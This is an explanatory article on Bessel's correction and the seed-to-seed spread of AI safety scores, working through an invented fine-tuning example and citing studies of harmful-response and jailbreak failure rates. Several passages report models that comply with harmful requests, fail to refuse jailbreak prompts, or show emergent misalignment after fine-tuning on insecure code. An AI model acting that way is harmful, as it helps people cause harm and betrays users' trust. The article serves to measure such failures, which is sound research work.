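# Bessel's correction and the seed-to-seed spread of AI safety scores

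## What seed-to-seed spread means for a safety score

Bessel's correction, named after the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel, changes the formula for the variance of a sample. One divides the sum of squared deviations from the average by n − 1 instead of n, the number of measurements. With a hundred measurements, the two divisors give nearly the same answer. AI safety researchers often have far fewer. They train a language model two, three or five times, run a safety test on each resulting model and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. The correction raises that standard deviation by about 12% with five models and about 41% with two.

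In an invented example, a team fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The team does this three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices in training. It then sends each model the same harmful requests and counts how often the model complies. The harmful-response rates are 12%, 15% and 21%, and the team wants to know how much the rate varies from seed to seed.

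### From three scores to a standard deviation

A *run* is one complete execution of the training procedure that produces one trained model. The *training seed* is the number that starts the random choices in a run. The *safety score* is a trained model's result on a safety test, here the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfils, so lower is better.

The mean of the three scores is 16%. The runs scored 4 points below, 1 point below and 5 points above it. These differences from the mean, called *residuals*, always sum to zero. Squaring them removes the signs and gives 16, 1 and 25.

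| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (12 + 15 + 21) / 3 | 16% |
| Sum of squared residuals | 16 + 1 + 25 | 42 |
| Corrected standard deviation, s | √(42 / 2) | 4.58 points |
| Uncorrected standard deviation, s_n | √(42 / 3) | 3.74 points |
| Standard error of the mean | s / √3 | 2.65 points |

The figure under each root sign is a *variance*, roughly an average squared distance from the mean. It is measured in squared percentage points, which are hard to picture. The *standard deviation* is its square root, which is in ordinary percentage points. It is one of the figures that papers print after a ± sign.

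The team wants to know the *true spread*, σ, which is the standard deviation its scores would settle toward if it kept training with new seeds, say ten thousand times. Three runs allow only an estimate of σ, and 4.58 and 3.74 are two such estimates. An *estimator* is a rule that turns a sample into an estimate. Its *bias* is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true value, so bias is a property of the rule, not of any single estimate.

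If a thousand teams each ran this procedure three times, the average of their sample means would be very close to the procedure's true mean, because the sample mean is an unbiased estimator. If they divided by n to compute their variances, the average of those variances would be too low, because each team measures its residuals from its own sample mean. Dividing by n − 1 corrects this bias. For any one team, the biased estimate may still be closer to the true variance.

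The last row of the table, unlike the two above it, gives the *standard error of the mean*, which indicates how well the team knows the procedure's average. The standard deviation indicates how far from that average the next run may land. More runs shrink the standard error towards zero, while the standard deviation settles near σ. A team with a hundred runs and the same s would have a standard error of 0.46 points, but its next model would still typically land about 4.6 points from the mean.

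*Error bars*, a set of notes for machine-learning students from the University of Edinburgh, recommends reporting the standard deviation of the models' performances, not a standard error, when readers want to know how much a future fit will vary. The notes add that papers are sometimes unclear about which of the two their error bars show. This can mislead readers, because the same three runs can be reported as "16 ± 4.58" using the standard deviation or "16 ± 2.65" using the standard error, and the second makes the procedure look steadier.

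### Which randomness the spread contains

Researchers use "seed" for more than one thing. A training seed is used during training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds to measure how much the results varied. The seed set the starting values of some of the added weights and the order of the training examples, while the data, settings and number of steps stayed the same. The benchmark was also fixed, and the model always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so any spread in the results had to come from training.

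A generation seed takes effect later, when a finished model produces text. Language models normally draw each next token at random from a list of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely candidates. The same model can therefore refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), such decisions flipped without any retraining, at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0, where a model should in principle repeat itself exactly.

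The test prompts are a sample too. If the team in the example had written different harmful requests, all three scores would have changed, largely in the same direction. A standard deviation across runs tested on identical prompts captures little of this uncertainty, even if the prompts are few or odd. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), a study of repeated training of Google's language model BERT, formally separates the randomness due to the choice of test examples, the seed of pretraining (the long first stage on general text) and the seed of fine-tuning.

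A training seed also doesn't fix a run completely. Graphics processors split calculations into parallel pieces, and rounding errors depend on the order in which the pieces finish. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, the effect can be as large as that of a new random initialisation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model two more times from its original seed. After the same safety training, the copies' weak spots were only slightly more similar to the original's than those of models from other seeds. The unit to count is therefore the run, for which the seed is a convenient label.

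### How far safety scores move between runs

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the invented one. Researchers at the National Research Council Canada fine-tuned two fairly small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3, on each of two datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset held 14,624 pairs, with no safety-related questions. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers trained with five seeds, for five epochs (passes through the data), and saved a copy of the model after each epoch.

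All copies then answered 440 unsafe instructions from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with ten prompts in each of 44 risk categories. A separate judge model classified each answer by whether it gave the requested help, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that did.

In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, the score could come out at 0.73 or at 0.82 depending on the seed. On 440 prompts that is a difference of about 40 answers. Not all of it need come from training. Fraser and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0 and at temperature 0.7, and they bring up this case while discussing 0.7, where randomness in training and randomness in generation compound. (They also tested single models repeatedly, and those scores moved as well.)

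Their error bands run from the lowest to the highest of the five models' scores, which puts limits on the standard deviation, s. If the extremes of five scores lie 9 points apart, s must fall between 3.2 and 4.9 points, wherever the middle three scores lie. The invented value of 4.58 points is within that range, though the range comes from the most variable case they found. A band from minimum to maximum can widen but never narrow as researchers add runs, so bands from three runs and from ten runs are not comparable.

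Such a spread matters more when the effect under study is small. The main finding of Fraser and colleagues held despite the spread, since fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset. Their result on temperature was less secure. The Llama-based models were on average more harmful at the higher temperature, but the bands overlapped so much that a researcher with a single fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise.

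Chang and colleagues have since measured the spread on a much larger set of models. They started from 25 pretraining datasets ("data recipes"), with three pretraining runs on each. They then put each pretrained model through the same further training, including safety training, twice with different seeds, which produced 150 models with one billion parameters each. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts twenty times. These prompts are harmful requests embedded in text meant to get past the model's safeguards. A model's score was the average rate at which it failed to refuse.

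The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in that score between models. The pretraining run within a recipe accounted for 32%, and the seed of the later training for the remaining 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. If the estimates are right, about half of the variation between models did not come from the data that a researcher would want to compare.

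From the same data, Chang and colleagues report that using one model's score to estimate its recipe's average gives a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Averaging three models from three pretraining runs reduces the error to 1.99 points, or 3.44 divided by √3. The averages of the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error with one model per recipe is about as large as the differences between recipes. Such single-model comparisons put two recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe.

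When a study reports a yes-or-no result, changing the seed can change the result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned the models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, and evaluated them with two seeds. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was highly significant.

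The contrast is limited evidence of a real difference, since a significant and a non-significant result may not differ significantly from each other. The models also answered at temperature 1.0, so part of the gap may come from random sampling when the models generated their answers. Still, a study with one seed would have classified these three models one way or the other depending on which seed it used.

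Some measurements vary much less between seeds. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on harmful medical advice and measured the drop in how often it turned down chances to expand its own resources. With reasoning switched on, the rate dropped by 12.1 and 12.4 points in two fine-tunes on entirely harmful data, and by 1.2 and 2.3 points in two fine-tunes on data that was three-quarters harmful. Two sets of answers from the same model typically differ by about 3 points in this test, so it could not have shown closer agreement between Kaplan's seeds.

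That is reassuring about this procedure, but two runs are weak evidence for a small spread. If scores follow a normal distribution with a true spread of 2 points, and the test has no measurement error, two runs would land within 1.1 points of each other about 30% of the time.

The spread can also differ between two tests of the same models and seeds, so the spread on one test is a poor guide to the spread on another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared three safety-training recipes for the model Qwen3-8B, with two seeds each. Over twelve epochs, the largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points for the rate of refusals of harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark.

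### Why researchers make so few runs

Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because computation is expensive. Their own study is a small example. When they extended it to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one fine-tune on Dolly cost $37.95 and one on Alpaca cost $17.42. They repeated the training with several seeds only on Alpaca.

Pretraining takes far more computation. Each BERT model by Sellam and colleagues took about 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips, or four and a half days on sixteen of them, and BERT is tiny by current standards. For a model with seven billion parameters, Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 hours per run on Nvidia's A100 processor, which is about twenty months on a single A100.

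Researchers may use their training budget to cover more models and datasets rather than more seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares how emergent misalignment shows itself in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. It uses one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and a second seed would have required another 104 fine-tunes, not counting the control models. This is a defensible choice for a survey of many models and datasets, but no single combination's result can be used to estimate its seed-to-seed spread.

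Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to keep in mind that five runs can provide either single-run results for five different models or a more robust estimate for one. They hold that some estimate of the uncertainty is necessary, despite the expense, to claim that one model is safer or one countermeasure works better than another.

### A procedure and a released model

Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an *artifact*, the particular model tested, and the *procedure* that created it, including the architecture, the training data and how the weights are initialized. The standard deviation across seeds describes the procedure. In the invented example, the procedure's estimated average harmful-response rate is 16%, with an estimated spread of 4.58 points, but none of the three models has that rate.

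Suppose the team releases the model that scored 12%. Its users interact only with that model, and the two sibling runs do not affect how harmful it is. Learning more about it requires further testing of that model. Bessel's correction is therefore almost no help to a regulator or customer who asks whether this particular model is acceptable.

The procedure matters when somebody runs it again. The team may retrain for its next version, another laboratory may adopt the method because a paper presents it as safe, or many customers may fine-tune the same base model on similar data in separate runs. All of them should expect a score around 16%, not 12%, and the spread indicates how far from that average their own scores may fall. If the team picked the 12% model because it was the best of three, reporting only that score would mislead anyone who reruns the procedure.

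*Cooking Up Risks* (2026) reports the accuracy of its food-safety filter for each of three training seeds, along with the standard deviation. It describes the standard deviation as a measure of variability between training seeds, not a confidence interval. The main text uses the seed with the lowest accuracy on questions unlike the training data.

The starting point of the procedure also has to be clear. A team that downloads one base model and fine-tunes it three times never repeats the pretraining, so its standard deviation cannot include differences between pretraining runs. In the data of Chang and colleagues, the seed of the later training accounted for 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance remaining within a data recipe, a little over a third. On those figures, a team that varied only the later seed would measure about 60% of the full standard deviation. That result would fairly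 describe the spread from applying that training to that base model, but it would be too small for any claim about models trained from scratch with the same data and safety training.

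## Why the variance needs n − 1 and the standard deviation stays too low

The squared residuals of the three invented runs, measured from the runs' own mean of 16%, sum to 42. The true variance, σ², is the average squared distance from the *true mean*, μ, which the team does not know because it is the average score over all the runs the procedure could produce. In 1823, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss was already correcting for the use of a sample's own mean in place of the true mean, and Weisstein notes in *Bessel's Correction* that Gauss probably deserves the credit more than Bessel.

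### What the sample mean does to the squared distances

The team can add up the squared distances of 12, 15 and 21 from any point.

| Point measured from | Squared distances | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 4 + 1 + 49 | 54 |
| 15% | 9 + 0 + 36 | 45 |
| 16% (sample mean) | 16 + 1 + 25 | 42 |
| 17% | 25 + 4 + 16 | 45 |
| 18% | 36 + 9 + 9 | 54 |

For any set of numbers, the sum of squared deviations is smallest when measured from the sample mean. The team's 42 is therefore smaller than the sum it would have found by measuring from μ, unless μ is exactly 16%. If μ is 18%, it is 12 too small.

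A few lines of algebra give the size of the shortfall in general. Write x for a run's score and x̄ for the sample mean. Each run's distance from the true mean has two parts:

x − μ = (x − x̄) + (x̄ − μ)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − μ)² = (x − x̄)² + 2(x − x̄)(x̄ − μ) + (x̄ − μ)²

Now add this up over all n runs. The factor (x̄ − μ) is the same for every run and the residuals (x − x̄) sum to zero, so the middle terms cancel. The last term appears n times. After rearranging,

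Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

where Σ means "sum over the runs". With μ at 18%, this reads 42 = 54 − 3 × 2².

The next step is to ask what each part comes to on average, if many teams repeat the whole experiment. A single squared distance (x − μ)² averages σ², because that is the definition of the variance, so n of them average nσ². The quantity (x̄ − μ)² is the squared error of the sample mean. That error is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n. Squaring it produces n squared errors, each averaging σ², and a number of products of one run's error with another's. The products average zero if the runs are uncorrelated. What remains is nσ² divided by n², or σ²/n, and multiplying by n leaves σ². Therefore

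average of Σ(x − x̄)² = nσ² − σ² = (n − 1)σ²

Dividing the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by n − 1 gives an estimator whose average is exactly the true variance, σ². Dividing by n gives one whose average is (n − 1)/n times σ², which is half the true variance with two runs, two-thirds with three, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Virtual Laboratories' *Random Samples*, part of an online statistics course, includes both results as exercises.

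Measuring deviations from the sample mean instead of the true mean lowers the expected sum of squared deviations by σ², however many runs there are. With a hundred runs, that is 1% of the total, but with two runs it is half.

Giles (2013) stresses that the corrected variance is unbiased for any distribution with a finite variance, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve. A percentage between 0 and 100 always has a finite variance, so the result covers harmful-response rates even when they bunch up near zero or split into two clusters.

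If the team knew μ, it could measure each run's deviation from μ. The squared deviations would then sum to nσ² on average, so the right divisor would be n, and Bessel's correction would make the estimate too large. This hardly ever happens with trained models, since nobody knows the true mean of a training procedure. A target or an earlier paper's average can't replace μ. If the team measured deviations from a company limit of 10%, for example, the result would mix how much the runs vary with how far the procedure's average is from the limit.

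### Degrees of freedom

Textbooks often explain n − 1 another way. The residuals of the three runs are −4, −1 and +5. They must sum to zero, so any two determine the third. Because only two are free to vary, the sample is said to have two *degrees of freedom* for estimating the variance. In *Which Standard Deviation?*, Downey compares this, for beginners, to thinking of three numbers that add up to 10, where you can choose the first two freely but not the third.

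Nitis Mukhopadhyay, a statistician at the University of Connecticut, recommends this explanation for first-year students in the IMS Bulletin's *Letter to the Editor* (2016). The letter uses the example 3, 4, 2, 4, 2, which has a mean of 3. The residuals are 0, 1, −1, 1 and −1, and their squares sum to 4. Only four of the five residuals are free to vary, so the variance is 4/4 = 1.

The count is correct, but it does not yet explain why to divide by it, since the sum still has five squares. Speed (2012), in *n vs n−1*, quotes the statistician Helen Walker, who wrote in 1940 that the concept "often seems almost mystical, with no practical meaning". Speed also admits to never having found a fully satisfactory simple explanation.

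Rewriting the sum for a small sample makes the connection easier to see. With three runs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the three squared residuals always add up to the same total as these two squares:

(x₁ − x₂)²/2 + (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃)²/6

For the invented runs, the pieces are 9/2 = 4.5 and 225/6 = 37.5, which add to 42. The true mean cancels out of both brackets. The difference between two uncorrelated runs has a variance of 2σ², so half its square averages σ². The second bracket has a variance of σ² + σ² + 4σ² = 6σ², so a sixth of its square also averages σ². The total, which the team wrote as three squares, is therefore the sum of two pieces that each average σ², and dividing it by two gives the average size of a piece. The sum of n squared residuals can always be rewritten as n − 1 such pieces in the same way.

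With a single run, the score equals the sample mean, so the residual is zero however much scores vary between seeds. Dividing by n would give a standard deviation of 0, suggesting that the procedure is perfectly repeatable. Dividing by n − 1 gives 0/0, which is appropriately undefined because one run contains no information about seed-to-seed spread.

The rule also applies when researchers estimate more than a mean. Giles discusses regression, where the divisor is n − k for a fitted model with k coefficients. Suppose a team fine-tunes five models on datasets of different sizes and fits a straight line to their safety scores. The line has a slope and an intercept, so the scatter around it has three degrees of freedom. Dividing by four, as if the team had estimated only a mean, would again make the procedure look steadier than it is.

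### Two runs with every outcome listed

In a smaller invented example that can be checked exactly, a training procedure produces a model with a harmful-response rate of either 10% or 30%, with equal chance. The true mean is 20%, and every run lies exactly 10 points from it, so σ² is 100 and σ is 10 points. A team that trains two models independently has four equally likely outcomes.

| Two scores | Sample mean | Sum of squared residuals | Variance with n − 1 | Variance with n | s | s_n |
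|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 30% | 20% | 200 | 200 | 100 | 14.14 | 10 |
| 30%, 10% | 20% | 200 | 200 | 100 | 14.14 | 10 |
| 30%, 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **20%** | **100** | **100** | **50** | **7.07** | **5** |

The corrected variance averages 100, the true value. The uncorrected variance averages 50, half the true value, as expected from the formula for two runs. The whole shortfall comes from the outcomes in which both runs give the same score. In those cases the sample mean equals that score, 10% or 30%, so both residuals are zero. A team that knew the true mean would measure deviations from 20%, divide by n, and get a variance of exactly 100 in all four cases.

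Half of the teams that apply the correction get 0 and half get 200, so none gets 100. Teams that divide by n get exactly 100 whenever their two scores differ. Unbiasedness is also only one criterion for choosing an estimator, and Speed notes that others favour dividing by n or even n + 1.

### What the square root changes

Papers generally report standard deviations, not variances, and the table shows that the correction removes only part of the standard deviation's bias. The true value σ is 10 points, but the uncorrected standard deviation averages 5 and the corrected one, s, averages 7.07.

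The gap comes from taking the square root. The two possible variances, 0 and 200, are equally far from 100, but the root of 200 is 14.14, which is 4.14 above 10, while the root of 0 is 10 below it. The square-root curve is steep near zero and flattens as it rises, so an overestimate of the variance raises the standard deviation less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. A curve that flattens like this is *concave*, so by a theorem called Jensen's inequality, the average of the roots cannot exceed the root of the average. Giles uses this theorem to show that s underestimates σ on average, even though s² is an unbiased estimator of the variance.

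The size of this bias depends on how much s itself varies from sample to sample. For any quantity, the variance equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. Applied to s, whose square averages σ², this gives

(average of s)² = σ² − variance of s

In the two-outcome example, s is 0 half the time and 14.14 the other half, so the variance of s is 50. Subtracting that from σ², which is 100, leaves 50, the square of the average s. The average s is therefore 7.07, while σ is 10. This bias would disappear if s were the same in every sample, but with only two or three runs s varies a great deal, so its average falls well short of σ.

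The standard error of the mean is also too low on average, since it is s divided by √n. But researchers should not adjust s before they calculate an ordinary confidence interval or a t-test. Giles points out that Student's t distribution, which both methods use, assumes the usual biased s. Enlarging s first would therefore correct for the bias twice.

### A repair for normally distributed scores

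To remove the bias, one has to know the average of s/σ, and this depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average depends only on the number of runs. Engineers call it *c4*:

c4 = √(2 / (n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The only facts needed here are Γ(1) = 1, Γ(1/2) = √π and Γ(x + 1) = x × Γ(x).

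Park and Wang (2022), in *Factors for Constructing Control Limits in the rQCC package*, derive the formula for c4. With normal scores, (n − 1)s²/σ² has the same distribution as the sum of n − 1 squared independent normal variables, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. These variables correspond to the free pieces from the rewritten sum above. Their squared sum follows the *chi-square distribution* with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the average of its square root is √2 × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2). Dividing this average by √(n − 1) gives c4.

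With two runs, the standard deviation s is the distance between the two scores divided by √2. The ratio s/σ is then the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and its average is √(2/π), or about 0.798.

| Runs | Average of s/σ (c4) | Average of s_n/σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.886 | 0.724 |
| 4 | 0.921 | 0.798 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.841 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.923 |

With three runs, dividing by n gives a standard deviation that is, on average, 72% of the true value. Bessel's correction raises that to 89%. The correction removes all of the bias in the variance, but only between 54% and 65% of the bias in the standard deviation at every sample size in the table. The remaining bias shrinks quickly with more runs. Oregon State University's *Publications and Resources on Statistical Process Control (SPC)* lists c4 as 0.9896 at 25 runs, so s is about 1% too low on average.

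Dividing s by c4 removes the rest of the bias. For the runs at 12%, 15% and 21%, that gives 4.58 / 0.886 = 5.17 points.

A shortcut that needs no table is to divide the sum of squared residuals by n − 1.5 and take the root, which gives √(42 / 1.5) = 5.29 points for the same runs. For normal scores, the result is on average 2.3% too high with three runs, 0.9% with four and 0.5% with five. With only two runs it is almost 13% too high, so c4 is the better correction there.

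These factors come from factory quality control. Walter Shewhart, who invented the control chart for monitoring production, published a version of them in 1931. According to *0.886 and all that* (Speed, 2013), Shewhart always divided by n, so the factor he published was the one in the right-hand column of the table, which engineers call c2. Shewhart or a successor later introduced c4 for the divisor n − 1. Park and Wang report that the quality-control manual of the American Society for Testing and Materials replaced c2 with c4 in 1976. Anyone taking a factor from an old handbook needs to check which divisor it assumes, because with three runs the two factors differ by 22%.

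Speed also describes an easy confusion over the number 0.886. To estimate σ, one *divides* s by it when there are three runs, because it is then the value of c4, but *multiplies* the average distance between pairs of normal scores by it. Both uses are correct, because the average distance between two normal scores is σ × 2/√π and c4 for three runs is √π/2. The invented runs are 3, 6 and 9 points apart, 6 on average, which gives an estimate of 5.32 points. With three runs, the average distance is always two-thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the pairwise estimate offers no protection against one odd run, despite its reputation for being less sensitive to outliers.

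### No single factor suits every distribution

The correction factor c4 assumes normally distributed scores, which the two-outcome procedure does not produce. The procedure's average s/σ is 0.707 (7.07/10), while c4 for two runs is 0.798. Dividing by c4 would raise the average estimate from 7.07 to 8.86 points, still well short of the true value of 10.

For other distributions, dividing by c4 overcorrects. Downey simulated about ten thousand samples of ten numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The true standard deviation is 2.887. The uncorrected estimates averaged 2.697 and the corrected ones 2.848, which is 98.7% of the true value. The c4 for ten values is 0.973, so dividing by it would have raised the average to about 2.93.

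Rare failures cause much larger errors. Suppose nine seeds out of ten give a model with a harmful-response rate of 10%, and one in ten gives a model at 50%. The true mean is 14% and σ is 12 points. A team that trains two models will see identical scores 82% of the time and report a spread of zero. In the other 18% of cases, s is 28.3 points. The corrected variance still averages 144, which equals σ², but s averages only 5.1 points, or 42% of σ. A third run does not help much, since all three runs give the same score 73% of the time.

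That example is invented, and smooth variation around an average may well be more common. But safety researchers have reason to worry about procedures that usually work and occasionally fail badly, and two or three scores cannot show whether a procedure is one of them. A team that divides by c4 therefore relies on an assumption about the distribution that it cannot check with its own runs, while the corrected variance needs no such assumption.

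### How much s varies from sample to sample

Besides being biased, the standard deviation of a few runs varies widely by chance. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2008), a standard reference for laboratories, calls this the "uncertainty of the uncertainty" and remarks that it can be surprisingly large. The second column below gives the Guide's figures for normal data, which are the typical error of the estimated standard deviation after division by c4, as a percentage of σ. The third column follows from the chi-square distribution, and the last shows the effect of the divisor alone.

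| Runs | Relative standard error | Chance that s is below half of σ | Increase from dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 38% | 41% |
| 3 | 52% | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 42% | 14% | 15% |
| 5 | 36% | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 24% | 1% | 5% |

With three runs, even after Bessel's correction, more than one team in five will report a spread less than half the true value σ, and about one in ten will report more than 1.5σ. For the invented runs, the candidate values for the spread were 3.74, 4.58, 5.17, 5.29 and 5.32 points. If σ is 5 points, an estimate from another three runs would typically be off by about 2.6 points, more than the whole range of those candidates.

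Adding runs reduces the error slowly. JCGM gives the approximation 1/√(2(n − 1)) for the relative error, so halving it takes four times as many degrees of freedom. A team with five runs would need 17 to reduce its error from 36% to about 18%. With fifty runs, the error is still 10%.

JCGM concludes that an uncertainty calculated from repeated measurements is not necessarily more reliable than one based on other knowledge, such as earlier data. A larger published experiment could therefore give a safety team a better estimate of the spread in its scores than its own three runs do, provided that the procedure and the test are closely comparable.

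Downey concludes that the choice of divisor "almost never matters in practice", because it makes no visible difference in a large sample and the estimate from a small one is too imprecise for it to matter. Downey allows an exception for small samples where it is really important to avoid underestimating the spread. Much safety testing fits that exception, because underestimating the spread makes a procedure look more dependable than it is.

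A second exception arises when someone averages many estimates, which Speed identifies as the original reason for Shewhart's factors. Averaging reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a reviewer collects twenty sets of three runs, all with the same true spread and normal scores, and averages the twenty values of s. The random error of that average is about 12%, close to the 11% bias that remains after Bessel's correction. With two hundred sets, the random error falls to under 4%, but the bias is still 11%, or 28% if every team divided by n. Speed considers this one of the few situations in which unbiasedness really matters.

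A medical model gives a real example of how much a standard deviation from three runs can change. GlucoPRISM turns readings from wearable glucose sensors into features for predicting conditions such as diabetes risk. In *GlucoPRISM*, Dukre, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained the model six times, changing only the pretraining seed and keeping the evaluation fixed. They scored each trained model on how well it ranks patients with a condition above patients without it, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and averaged the scores over 14 combinations of task and patient group.

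For the first three seeds, the mean score was 68.01 and the standard deviation was 0.15. For all six, the mean was 68.44 and the standard deviation was 0.53, about three and a half times as large. The paper uses the three-seed figures in its main comparisons because the competing models the team trained also had three seeds each.

More draws from one distribution should leave the corrected variance unchanged on average. They should raise the average of s only slightly, from 0.886σ with three seeds to 0.952σ with six if the scores are normal. Dukre and colleagues write that the extra seeds widened the spread without shifting the estimate, as one would expect if all six came from the same distribution, but neither part of that is quite right. The increase they report could be due to chance, but if six independent scores come from one normal distribution, the first three will have a spread this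 small relative to that of all six only about 5% of the time.

The mean also rose by 0.43 points, nearly three times the standard deviation of the first three scores and about five times their standard error of 0.09. The three later seeds must have averaged about 68.9. A reader who had seen only "68.01 ± 0.15" would not have expected such scores from the same procedure.

The model leads GlucoFM, the competitor whose design it builds on, by 2.16 points, which is still large compared with either standard deviation. The number of seeds affected the standard deviation far more than the choice of divisor. Switching the divisor would have changed the three-seed standard deviation by about 0.03 points, while adding three seeds changed it by 0.38.

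## What the argument assumes about the runs

The derivation of n − 1 relied on the runs having the same true mean and uncorrelated errors. It also assumed that every run had the same variance, σ², but this assumption is unnecessary. Vardeman and Wendelberger (2005), in *The Expected Sample Variance of Uncorrelated Random Variables with a Common Mean*, prove that if the scores are uncorrelated and share a mean, s² is an unbiased estimator of the average of their variances.

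### The proof

Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the residuals unchanged. One can therefore subtract the true mean μ and work with the errors, e = x − μ, which average zero over repeated samples. The sum of squared residuals is then Σe² − nē², where ē is the mean of the n errors. Multiplying out nē² gives 1/n times the sum of all the squared errors and all the products of two different errors. Collecting the terms and dividing by n − 1 gives

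s² = (mean of the squared errors) − (mean of the products of two different errors)

If μ is 18%, the invented runs at 12%, 15% and 21% have errors of −6, −3 and +3 points. The squared errors have a mean of 18. The products of each pair of errors are 18, −18 and −9, with a mean of −3. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives 21, the same variance as dividing 42, the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, by 2.

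Over repeated samples, each squared error averages to the variance of its run, and each product of two runs' errors averages to their covariance. If the runs are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero, so the average of s² is the mean of the variances.

Unequal variances can arise when a team tests two of its models on many prompts and the third on only a few, which makes the third measured score noisier. If the three variances are 25, 25 and 40, s² averages 30, although no single run has that variance. The square of the usual standard error, s²/3, then averages 10, which equals the variance of the mean of the three scores, (25 + 25 + 40)/9. Vardeman and Wendelberger therefore regard the usual standard error as justified even when the variances differ.

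The runs don't have to be independent either, as long as they are uncorrelated. Suppose some software setting makes all the scores in a batch of runs either tightly bunched or widely scattered, without pushing them up or down together. If the first run lands far from the true mean, the second is more likely to as well, so the runs are dependent. But they are uncorrelated, because knowing the first score doesn't help predict whether the second will be above or below the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 points in half the batches and 6 in the other half, the overall variance is (4 + 36)/2 = 20, and s² averages 20 over many batches, although in any one batch it estimates either 4 or 36.

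### Results that need more than this

Several common calculations need independent, normally distributed scores with equal variances. One is dividing s by c4 to remove its remaining bias. Another is the chi-square interval, a range for σ calculated from s and the chi-square distribution. A third is the exact t interval for the true mean, which extends a multiple of the standard error either side of the sample mean. This multiple comes from Student's t distribution and is large when there are few runs.

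Vardeman and Wendelberger note that if normal scores have unequal variances, s² no longer follows a chi-square distribution but behaves like a weighted average of several independent chi-square variables. In the extreme case where nearly all the variance comes from one of three runs, s averages 80% of the square root of the mean variance, instead of the 89% given in the table for three runs. The 80% figure is the value of c4 for two runs.

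Departures from normality can do far more damage. In the rare-failure example, where one seed in ten gives a much more harmful model, a team with two runs gets identical scores 82% of the time. Its 95% t interval then has zero width and misses the true mean of 14%. In the other 18% of cases, the interval is wide enough to include every possible rate. The interval therefore contains the true mean 18% of the time instead of 95%. A third run raises this to 27%.

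### When the runs share something

The formula from the proof also covers correlated runs. Suppose every run has variance σ² and every pair of runs has the same correlation, ρ. The covariance of each pair is then ρσ², so

average of s² = σ² − ρσ² = σ²(1 − ρ)

The sample mean is the sum of n scores divided by n. The variance of the sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so

variance of x̄ = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

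A positive correlation between runs therefore makes s² too small and makes the sample mean less certain than σ²/n implies. Both effects understate the uncertainty.

Suppose three runs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and a true standard deviation of 5 points. Then s² averages 12.5, half the true variance of 25. The usual estimate of the sample mean's variance, s²/3, averages 4.17, while the true value is 16.67. Taking square roots gives 2.04 and 4.08 points, so the root-mean-square of the usual standard error is half the true standard error.

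Bessel's correction can't fix this. To make the variance estimate unbiased, the team would have to divide the sum of squared residuals by (n − 1)(1 − ρ), which is 1 here, instead of by n − 1, which is 2. That requires knowing ρ, which the team can't estimate from three equally correlated runs. Each score can be treated as the sum of the true mean, a part shared by all the runs, and a part specific to that run. Subtracting the sample mean also removes the shared part, so the residuals are the same whether that part is +10 points or zero.

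The table gives the factor by which the usual standard error is too small, again as a root mean square.

| Runs | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.51 | 2.00 |
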